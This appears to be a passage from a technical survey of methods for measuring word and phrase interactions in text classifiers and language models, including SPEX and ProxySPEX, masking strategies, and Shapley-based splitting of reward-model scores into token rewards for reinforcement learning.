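In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue that phrase scores should be non-additive and context independent. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means that the score should stay the same when the words around the phrase change. This second requirement follows from how they measure interactions. To find what two phrases gain or lose by being combined, they subtract the value of each phrase on its own, so neither phrase's own value can already include the other's effect.

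Contextual decomposition does not meet the second requirement, because the formula for β's share includes γ. If β is 1 and γ is 0, β's share is tanh(1) = 0.76. If γ is 2, the share falls to 0.40, although the phrase is the same. A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition, changes this formula, but the way it divides the constant terms still depends on γ.

The alternative from Jin and colleagues that is easiest to apply is called sampling and occlusion. It works with any judge:

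1. Choose a phrase and remove the words next to it, up to a set number N.
2. Have a small language model, trained on similar texts, fill the gap with new words. Repeat this K times.
3. Score each new text twice, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place.
4. Average the K differences.

As a formula, the phrase's score is

φ(p) = (1/K) × Σ (score of sample k with p − score of sample k without p)

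Suppose we are scoring "good" in "not good", and the language model replaces "not" with "very", "quite" and, by chance, "not" again. In this invented example, "very good" scores 1.3 and "very" 0.1, a difference of 1.2; "quite good" scores 0.8 and "quite" 0, a difference of 0.8; and "not good" and "not" have their usual scores of −1 and −0.2, a difference of −0.8. The score for "good" is the average of these differences, 0.4. Without the third sample it would be 1. The score no longer depends on the word that was originally next to "good", but it does depend on how often the language model produces a negation. It is still an average, but over likely neighbours instead of masked versions. Words more than N places away also stay unchanged, so with a small N the score is only partly independent of the context.

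The researchers used N = 10 and K = 20. They compared each method's phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases, for an LSTM and for BERT. One alternative gave the classifier only the phrase, which amounts to using the coalition value.

| Method | Correlation with ratings, LSTM | Correlation with ratings, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.565 | 0.663 |
| Phrase alone | 0.559 | 0.489 |
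| Masking the phrase in its original context | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.473 | 0.307 |

Sampling worked barely better than scoring the phrase alone on the LSTM, but much better on BERT, possibly because a sentence fragment was less like the text BERT was trained on.

In another experiment, participants ranked the explanations by how much each would make them trust the model, and placed sampling and occlusion above agglomerative contextual decomposition. Explanations do better on both the correlations and the rankings when their scores look right to people, so an accurate explanation of a judge that misreads a phrase would do worse.

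### Second derivatives

The second derivative of a score with respect to two inputs measures how the effect of one changes as the other changes. It is the continuous counterpart of the second difference. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, build their method, Integrated Hessians, by applying Integrated Gradients twice. Integrated Gradients gives each input i a share of the score. That share is itself a function of all the inputs, so a second application can divide it among them. For two different inputs the result is

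Γ(ij) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where x′ is the reference point, both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the formula evaluates the derivative at x′ + αβ(x − x′). (Here α and β are just positions along the path.) Each input also has a main effect Γ(ii), which is what remains of its share after subtracting its interactions with all the others. Together these values sum to the difference between the score and the score at the reference point.

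For "not good", let g and n go from 0 to 1 as "good" and "not" go from absent to present. The simplest function through the four scores is f = g − 0.2n − 1.8gn. Its mixed second derivative is −1.8 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ is −0.45. Γ is counted once for each order of the two words, so the pair gets −0.9. The main effects are 0.55 for "good" and −0.65 for "not". Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of the Shapley–Taylor index, but Shapley–Taylor gives the pair the whole −1.8, while Integrated Hessians puts half of it into the main effects. This is why the main effect of "good" is 0.55, although "good" alone scores 1.

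Many networks contain a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such networks consist of linear pieces, so their second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape before computing the explanation. This replacement requires no retraining.

Two sentiment classifiers gave opposite labels to the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, called it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network called it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its largest interactions were negative ones between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". Both networks combined words non-additively, but only DistilBERT combined the right ones. In another sentence, several negative adjectives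 described the same film and interacted positively with each other. They were still criticisms, but each additional one mattered less because the score was already low. A positive interaction between two unfavourable words can therefore reflect either redundancy or reversal, as can a negative one.

The method is slower than competing methods for a few inputs but scales better. The researchers estimated that even a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 500 inputs and 1,000 examples.

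### Groups that form a tree

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) scores only grammatical units such as "the kitten", which it gets from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree. It then finds the word weights whose sums come closest to those scores. For example, suppose "not" scores −0.2, "good" scores 1 and "not good" scores −1. The best fit gives "not" a weight of −0.8 and "good" a weight of 0.4. Without the phrase, the weights would be −0.2 and 1, so adding it lowers each by 0.6. The total change, −1.2, is the method's interaction score for the phrase. In one film review, the strongest interaction in BERT was between "funny" and "but perilously slight", which indicates that BERT had detected the concession. The number of calls to the judge grows only in proportion to the number of words, but the method ignores interactions between sentences, so it would miss the link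 between a sprained ankle and the ironic praise in the next sentence.

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, also take their groups from a parse tree. They require that a group never be less important than its parts together. A group's raw score is the integral of the slope of the model's output in the direction of that group. Written out, this is

raw score of S = (sum of the Integrated Gradients of the inputs in S) / (length of S's change from the reference point)

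The method takes absolute values, rescales them to sum to 1 and calls them dividends. The importance of a phrase is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, including its own. However, the raw score contains no second derivative, so a group's dividend does not measure interaction. For the additive function x₁ + x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the raw scores are 1, 1 and 2/√2, and the pair gets a dividend of 0.41 although nothing interacts. Conversely, in the paper's own example, "Frenetic but not really funny", the phrase "not really funny" contributes almost nothing beyond its words, even though it contains a negation. Its importance is 0.454, and its three words have 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453. This is probably because each word consists of hundreds of separate numbers in the network, and their individual dividends take up nearly the whole total.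 Sikdar and colleagues support the method with axioms and examples only. They object to tests that delete words, because these tests give the model inputs unlike its training data.

Other methods build the tree from the judge's own scores. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the Shapley interaction index between the two sides is lowest. To save time, it considers only a few neighbouring spans when it computes the index. It scores each resulting span by how confidently the classifier would choose the same label from that span alone. For the negative review "a waste of good performance", the most important span was "waste of good". This isn't a grammatical unit, since "good" belongs with "performance", so the span that matters most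 to a classifier can differ from the phrases in the grammar. *PE* (2024) points out that HEDGE can't link words that are far apart. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) removes this limitation by comparing every pair of word groups, but the number of calculations then grows with the square of the text's length.

### Tests on languages with known rules

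If the interactions inside a judge followed grammar, we should be able to rebuild a sentence's parse tree from them. Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, tried this with agglomerative contextual decomposition and two LSTMs trained on sentiment. On a scale where identical trees score 100, the resulting trees scored about 30 for similarity to a standard parser's trees, while random trees scored 27.6. They also trained new sentiment models that followed the trees, and these did much worse with the LSTM's trees than with the parser's.

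This could be the fault of the method or of the LSTMs, which may not have needed much grammar to classify reviews. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, reduced the uncertainty by using artificial languages with known rules. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Generate strings that obey a rule, and spoil some of them by changing a single symbol.
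2. Train a small network to tell the two kinds apart until it makes no mistakes on either the training strings or new ones. It then has to be using the rule or something equivalent.
3. Compute the interaction of every pair of symbols with each method.
4. For each symbol, rank its interactions with all the others and record where its true partner comes, from 0 for last to 1 for first. A method that guesses scores about 0.5 on average.

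In one language the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. In another, each string was a correctly nested sequence of round and square brackets, so each bracket's partner was the one that closed or opened it.

The results depended heavily on what replaced a masked symbol. The table shows scores for the bracket language when the replacement is a row of zeros and when it is the corresponding bracket of the other type, so that "(" becomes "[". Group ablation, a simple method included for comparison, measures the effect of masking two symbols at once.

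| Method | Zeros | Other type of bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 |

A small example shows why the filler matters so much. Take the string "()[]" and a perfect judge that gives 1 to a correct string and 0 to any other. If masking a bracket changes its type, masking one bracket of a matching pair spoils the string and masking both repairs it. The Shapley interaction index is then 4/3 for brackets that match and 1/3 for brackets that don't. But suppose a masked bracket becomes a blank, and the judge gives 0 to any string with a blank in it. The judge now behaves like the one that accepts a proof only when every step is there, and all six pairs of brackets get the same value, 1/3. The judge still applies the rule perfectly, but the explanation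 contains no trace of which brackets belong together. (A real network's response to a row of zeros is harder to predict.)

Swapping bracket types worked only because the researchers knew the rule in advance. A more general method, filling the gaps with symbols that fit the remaining ones, gave 0.989 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.991 for Shapley–Taylor. This was possible because they could generate every string in the language up to a certain length. For English, another language model would have to supply the fillers.

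The best type of filler depended on the method. In the language with two identical symbols, Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with fillers from correct strings and 0.31 with fillers from spoiled ones. Archipelago, a method that sorts symbols into interacting groups, scored 0.24 and 1.00 respectively. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that these two methods consistently fail, which is true of the bracket language, but in this language each method had a perfect score with one type of filler.

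They then turned to English, using a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Nobody knows which interactions this model uses, so they took each word's partner to be the word it depends on in the parse tree. For example, an adjective's partner is the noun it describes.

| Method | Zeros | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 |
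| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 |

Most of these scores are well above chance, so the interactions match grammar to some degree. But filling masked positions with zeros worked poorly on the artificial bracket language and was among the best settings for English, so success on an artificial language did not predict which settings would work on a real one. The highest score came from group ablation, which does not isolate interactions. Even for an additive judge, which has no interactions, masking two words has an effect equal to the sum of their separate shares. Agreement with the parse tree correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's verdict on a sentence.

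### Syntax and idioms in language models

Words that depend on each other grammatically often stand close together, and nearby words tend to interact more whatever their grammatical relation, so a fair test has to separate the effect of grammar from that of distance. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) did this for two early language models. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the ones before it (an autoregressive model), and BERT fills in a missing token from both sides (a masked model). For each pair of tokens in Wikipedia passages, the researchers estimated a Shapley–Taylor interaction for every number in the model's output, then combined these into one overall size.

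Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when the pair was farther from the token to predict. The researchers therefore compared only pairs that matched on both distances, and checked whether tokens separated by fewer branches in the parse tree interacted more strongly.

In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation between distance in the parse tree and the ranking of interactions had the expected sign. In BERT, the signs were mixed. The paper calls the link in GPT-2 strong, but the correlations are between −0.05 and −0.09, so distance in the parse tree accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking.

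An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion about the two models. It reported the expected sign in both and a stronger link in BERT. The earlier version cut each passage to 50 tokens and the 2025 version cut it to 20, which may explain part of the difference. The later version, published at a major conference on computational linguistics, is the one to cite. Because the link is small and moves from one model to the other between versions, it is weak evidence about either model.

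The results for idioms are more convincing. The 2025 paper compares ordinary pairs of tokens with pairs inside fixed expressions. In some of these expressions, such as "near miss", the words keep their usual meanings, while in others, such as "close call", they don't. In both models, tokens in either kind of expression interacted more than the average pair the same distance apart, and tokens in the second kind interacted most. The words in both kinds often occur together, so familiarity alone does not easily explain the difference between them, and the change in meaning probably plays a part.

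None of this shows that a model understands what it combines. Singhvi and colleagues measured the size of an interaction but not its direction, so their measure could not distinguish a judge that lowers its score for "not good" from one that raises it by the same amount. The two models were predicting words, not judging texts, and the researchers did not test whether changing the interactions would change how a model handles a sentence.

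A sentiment judge isn't necessarily bad if its interactions correspond only weakly to syntax. The effects of many syntactically related words add up, as in a review that praises "good acting" and "lovely music". The judge needs interactions where one part of a text changes the effect of another, and the parse tree alone doesn't show where that happens.

A more direct test would keep the words the same and move the negation. The negative interaction should be between "not" and "clever" in "The plot is not clever but the acting is good", and between "not" and "good" in "The plot is clever but the acting is not good". A judge that always linked "not" to the next word would also pass, so the test would need phrases such as "not only good", in which "good" should keep its positive effect.

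## Finding interactions in long texts

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, and one of 1,000 words has 499,500. Each coalition value requires a separate call to the judge, so the number of calls largely determines how much compute an explanation takes.

The shapiq library of Muschalik and colleagues contains several estimators that work from a sample of the masked versions. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ estimate the Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values and Shapley–Taylor, but they estimate Faith-Shap only for groups of the largest size. KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits a weighted regression, estimates the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values. All of them compute a value for every group up to the chosen order. This is manageable for a sentence, but a page has too many groups, so methods that scale to a page search only for the few that matter.

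### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, treat the judge's scores as a signal and look for its strongest components. Their method, the Spectral Explainer, uses the Fourier transform for functions of on/off inputs. Each group of words T has a coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S)

where the sum runs over every set S of words that a masked version keeps. The coefficient is half the difference between two averages: the score when the text keeps an even number of T's words, and the score when it keeps an odd number. For "not good", the versions with both words or neither average −0.5, and those with one word average 0.4, so F is −0.45. Multiplying by 4 gives the familiar interaction of −1.8. In longer texts, the same multiplication gives a pair's second difference averaged over all versions of the surrounding text, with equal weights. Game theorists call this the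 Banzhaf interaction index.

Pure interactions amplify errors, though they would be a more obvious target than Fourier coefficients. The pure interaction of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages them. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on pure interactions failed in practice for this reason.

With the usual settings, SPEX works as follows:

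1. Give each word a random selection of eight switches, and keep the word if an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 256 settings, so this produces 256 masked versions for the judge to score.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to the 256 scores. This gives 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full text is part of exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
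3. Choose a set of words and flip them in every version, so that kept words become masked and masked words return. Score the versions again. A group's coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's words. If flipping "not" alone changes the sign, for example, then "not" belongs to the group.
4. Repeat all this with two more random selections of switches. Subtract each recovered coefficient from the sums that contain it, which can expose others, and continue until no more appear.

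Flipping one word at a time would take n rounds for a text of n words. SPEX takes its flipped sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs only about 5 × log₂ n rounds. A standard decoding algorithm then identifies the group from the pattern of signs. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some signs wrong, but the basic decoder still succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the group is at most five.

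A text of 93 to 215 words needs 40 flipped sets in addition to the unflipped versions, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 calls. A text ten times as long needs only about a third more calls. The method saves no calls on short texts. For 14 words it uses 21,504, more than the 16,384 possible masked versions. Once the coefficients are known, closed formulas convert them into Shapley values or any of the interaction indices without further calls.

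Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score)

on 10,000 random masked versions of each text. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. DistilBERT scored the film reviews. For DROP, which asks for arithmetic and counting over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several articles, the score was how readily a small Llama model would give its original answer again. Faith-Banzhaf is a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all masked versions equally.

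| Text | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf (highest order run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 (order four) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 (order two) |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | too costly |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 (order two) |
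| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, by about 20% on the longest reviews, though much of the variation in the scores remains unexplained. Shapley values did far worse than LIME, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. This test does not suit them because their additive fit has to be exact for the full and the empty text, while a random version of a 1,000-word review nearly always keeps between 450 and 550 words. Because these versions are so far from the full text, a high R² also does not guarantee a good prediction when an editor removes a single word.

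Individual cases show what the extra terms can reveal. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive shares, while SPEX finds the interaction between them as a double negative. In another case, a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people, and pulling a lever to divert it might strain the reader. The question is whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative values to many words in the sentence about strain, even though strain is another reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, which confirmed that it had been hurting the model's performance.

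### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls are practical with DistilBERT but too expensive with a large commercial model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. The method scores randomly masked versions of the text and uses the results to train boosted decision trees, which stand in for the judge and take little compute to run. Each tree branches on which words are present and outputs a number, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

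The interactions can be computed from the trees without further model calls. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) uses the fact that a tree has an exact Fourier representation. For example, a tree might split first on whether "not" is present and then on whether "good" is, with the four scores from the earlier example at its leaves. In the branch without "not", the coefficient of "good" is −0.5, and in the branch with "not" it is 0.4. The coefficient of the pair is half the difference between these two coefficients, (−0.5 − 0.4)/2 = −0.45, which matches the direct calculation. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients (about 200 were enough in the tests) and can refit them to the judge's scores.

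Trees are well suited to finding interactions because when a group of parts has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues listed the groups with the largest coefficients for 20 reviews and 20 captioned images. When they removed one part at a time from each group, the smaller group was also on the list in more than 80% of cases.

Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation itself. The judge that accepts a three-step proof only when it is complete has a single pure interaction, but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the steps. Any effect that requires several words to be present together will look hierarchical in this way.

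Double negation can break the pattern. Suppose a judge scores "good" at 1, reverses the sign for each of two negations, and gives 0 whenever "good" is missing. Averaged over all masked versions, none of the three words has any effect by itself. A tree normally splits first on the word with the largest average effect, so this rule would not favor any of the three. Butler and colleagues' simulations confirm that boosted trees do poorly when large interactions occur without smaller ones among the same words. SPEX does not rely on those smaller interactions.

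For a 300-word review, the tests used between about 4,900 and 19,700 masked versions. Across reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, an additive fit that sets small shares to zero. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of versions grew, but LASSO stopped. Removing the parts that ProxySPEX ranked highest also changed the output over 20% more than removing the parts that LASSO ranked highest. The paper's main text names 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix names a 3-billion one, so the results are uncertain evidence about how the method behaves as models grow.

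In 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced ProxySHAP, which reads Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from the trees. The Fourier step in ProxySPEX can take time proportional to 4^d for trees of depth d, while the new calculation needs only one pass through the trees for each interaction. It can also correct the stand-in's mistakes:

interaction in the judge = interaction in the trees + interaction in what the trees get wrong

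Estimates of the last term are noisy, and they get noisier as the number of parts and the group size grow. The paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of calls is far greater than n^(k−1) for groups of up to k parts. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ. But the paper scored every version to get exact answers only for inputs of up to 25 parts. Its larger tests with known answers used tables, graphs and artificial functions, so ProxySHAP's lead on long texts is an extrapolation. The shapiq library now also includes ProxySPEX, with LightGBM trees as the default stand-in.

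Finding the right groups is different from predicting scores. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this agreement does not show that the groups match human reasoning, because people marked which facts supported the answer, not how those facts interact. It also notes that the method's tests cover only a few datasets.

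### When the important interactions are few

All these methods depend on sparsity, meaning that most possible interactions are close to zero. Two papers provide evidence of sparsity in language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs on all masked inputs with little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found similar sparsity in samples of 20 prompts for each model-dataset pair.

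*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) sets out three conditions under which sparsity follows:

- The model has no interactions above some maximum order.
- The average score, measured from v(∅), never falls as more parts of the text become visible.
- The average score does not collapse too fast as parts disappear. With k′ parts visible it is at least (k′/k)^p times the average with k parts, for some fixed positive p.

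Each of the earlier worked examples violates one of the last two conditions. The table gives the average score over all versions that keep a given number of parts.

| Example | No parts | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not good" | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | – |
| Wooden acting, gripping story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sprained ankle, ironic praise | 0 | 0.25 | −1.5 | – |
| Boiling water at low pressure | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | – |

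In the concession, the average never falls as parts are added, but removing one part drops it from 0.8 to 0. The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, so these failures don't mean there are many interactions. "Not good", for example, has only one interaction. The interactions in a long review with a few negations should still be sparse, because each negation mostly affects a few words in its scope.

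The number of interactions in a concession or conditional depends heavily on how the text is divided into parts. If each of five words in a complaint interacts with "although" and each of four words in a compliment, there are at least 20 three-way interactions between words. Using whole clauses as parts reduces these to a single interaction.

Irony spread over a passage is harder. Suppose a review praises a film, and only ten details taken together reveal that the praise is ironic. If each detail has a one-half chance of being masked, all ten remain in only 1 of 1,024 masked versions on average. An explanation that treats the praise as sincere would therefore be right about almost every masked version but wrong about the full review. If any one of the ten details is enough to reveal the irony, the details seem not to matter, because random masks almost never remove them all. *Cross-LLM Consistency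 in Inference* uses OR interactions, which can represent such redundancy as a single term, but the masked versions must still include cases where all the details are missing. Testing an explanation on the full text, and on versions with only a few parts masked, would expose the mistake in the first example. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues report results separately for ironic or negated texts.

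### What replaces a masked word

Removing "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, which any sentiment judge can score. But if you remove the main clause from the sentence about wooden acting, you get "Although the acting is wooden", a fragment unlike most of the judge's training data. The score may then change because the grammar is broken rather than because the praise is gone.

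Four ways of masking "not good" give four different interactions. All the scores are invented, and the full phrase always scores −1.

| Replacement | "not" masked | "good" masked | Both masked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Filler token | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Words sampled from a language model | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.3 |
| "Bad" for "good", and nothing for "not" | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3.5 |

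Deleting a word brings its neighbours together and may create new phrases. Deleting one token usually does little damage, and in *Double Trouble* (2021) it lowered classifiers' accuracy by only about one to four points. But this is weak evidence that deletion does little damage in SPEX and ProxySPEX, whose masks remove about half of a text at once.

**Filler tokens** replace a word while keeping the others in place. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting "is" raised the attention between two of the remaining words to 0.12, while replacing it with the token for an unknown word raised it only to 0.08. The paper prefers this token to the mask token because models like BERT are trained to guess a word wherever the mask token appears. In the table, such a judge might read "not" plus a filler as a complaint, since people often negate favourable words, and this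 would shrink the interaction. The wrong filler can also have an effect large enough to hide all others. In *OmniTrace* (2026), replacing a random passage with copies of an average embedding caused a loss of 1.70 nats per token (a measure of lost probability) regardless of the passage, compared with 0.03 for blank tokens.

If a judge's internals are accessible, it can also be made to ignore a token entirely. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* does this by setting the token's entry in the attention mask to zero, so no substitute adds information. If the token is masked only after the model has processed the text, the other words' representations still contain traces of it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared such late masking with real deletion and found that the predicted class probabilities agreed only weakly.

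**Sampled replacements** produce natural text but, as with sampling and occlusion, they sometimes restore the negation. The sampled row uses an assumed rate of one in four, which makes the interaction look weaker. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that replacements are also limited because a preposition can restrict which verbs fit, and a replacement must often have the same number of tokens as the original. More natural text does not ensure better explanations. *Double Trouble* found that replacements from BERT gave worse attributions than simple deletion, and *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that such replacements made one method ten times slower with no significant benefit.

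**Rewriting** can replace a word with its opposite. The last row of the table compares "good" with "bad" instead of with nothing, and the interaction nearly doubles because "not" now reverses a larger difference. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* favours such opposite-sentiment replacements. Rewriting a text without changing its meaning tests whether a judge responds to the meaning of a phrase or to its exact words, which masking cannot show. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) describes a hypothetical model whose score jumps whenever someone rephrases the prompt, though masking the original wording has no effect. It also describes the reverse, in which masking the wording ruins the score but an equivalent rewording leaves it unchanged.

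How words are removed can change which attribution method scores better. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion. With retrieved text, their win rate was 42.6%, while gradient-based explanations reached 83.4%. On long film reviews, most models' explanations did better with retrieved text, probably because deletion left so little of the review. *SyntaxShap* (2024), however, found that blocking attention and inserting random tokens gave similar results for Mistral 7B and the same ranking of methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical masking.

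Another remedy is to train the judge on masked texts so that they become familiar, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that retraining is expensive and requires a modifiable model. Retraining also produces a different judge, so an explanation of the new judge may not apply to the original.

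Finding interactions in a long text requires automatic masking. Once SPEX or ProxySPEX has picked out a pair of clauses, testing that pair takes only four scores, so a person can write the four versions of the text by hand, keep each one grammatical, and check whether the interaction is still there.

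## Turning a judge's verdict into token and span rewards

Someone explaining a single score can test a doubtful interaction by hand. That isn't possible in training, which automatically uses the shares from thousands of answers as rewards for another model, the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

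### One reward for a whole answer

The policy writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Each update adds up one term per token:

Σ Aₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ)

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the policy gave to token yₜ given the preceding text, and ∇ log π(yₜ) is the change to the policy's weights that would make this token more likely. The advantage Aₜ scales that change, and its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

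The judge usually scores only the finished text, so every token's advantage has to come from that one score. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and gives the result to every token of that answer. Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in the right answers then has an advantage of 1, and every token in the wrong ones has −1. If a right answer contains a false step that the policy later corrects, training makes the false step more likely as well. This error averages out only after many answers, once false steps have appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

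A single reward gives less information about each token as the text gets longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that solutions to easy maths problems typically take about 500 tokens, while the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on a 2025 competition. In one software engineering setup, agents used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. With a single reward for the whole run, one wrong action on the third turn brings the same penalty to dozens of correct actions after it.

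Spreading the reward over the text helps because many algorithms update each token according to its future return, the sum of the rewards at that token and after it:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A token cannot influence earlier rewards, so its future return excludes them. In an invented example, an answer has three spans and a total reward of 1. If the whole reward comes at the end, all three spans have a future return of 1. If the spans have rewards of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, their future returns are 1, 0.5 and 0.7. The first span still gets the full total, but the second no longer gets credit for the first span's 0.5. Another common algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also trains a second network to predict the future return, and its advantages measure how far the rewards depart from that prediction.

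### Dividing a reward model's score

An early way to get per-token rewards was to reuse numbers that the reward model computes anyway. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the attention weights of the reward model's last layer, which determine how much each token feeds into the final representation. Their method, attention-based credit, averages these weights over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the answer. Token t then gets

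rₜ = β × aₜ × r, plus (1 − β) × r if it is the last token

where aₜ is its attention weight, r is the answer's score and β sets how much of the score to spread out. The method costs almost nothing, and Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training.

Attention weights cannot be negative, so every token in an answer with a positive score gets some positive reward, even a token that lowered the score. A large weight shows that the reward model used a token, but not whether the token raised the score. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object in *SCAR* that much of the reward model's computation happens before its last layer. In their sample review, much of the attention-based credit went to the final full stop.

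SCAR, or Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards, uses Shapley values instead:

1. Divide the answer into tokens, into phrases from a parser, or into sentences, depending on its length.
2. Keep some of the parts in place, fill the positions of the others with empty spaces, and have the reward model score the result. This is v(S), with v(∅) set to 0 by definition.
3. Estimate each part's Shapley value φᵢ.
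4. Put α × φᵢ on the last token of each part, and (1 − α) × v(N) on the last token of the answer.

With α = 0 this is ordinary training with one final reward, and with α = 1 the Shapley values replace the final reward. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 in two experiments and 1 in the third. The total reward is the same for every α, and they use this to prove that the best policy is also the same. Shapley values can be negative, so a part that lowers the score can get a penalty even when the whole answer scores well.

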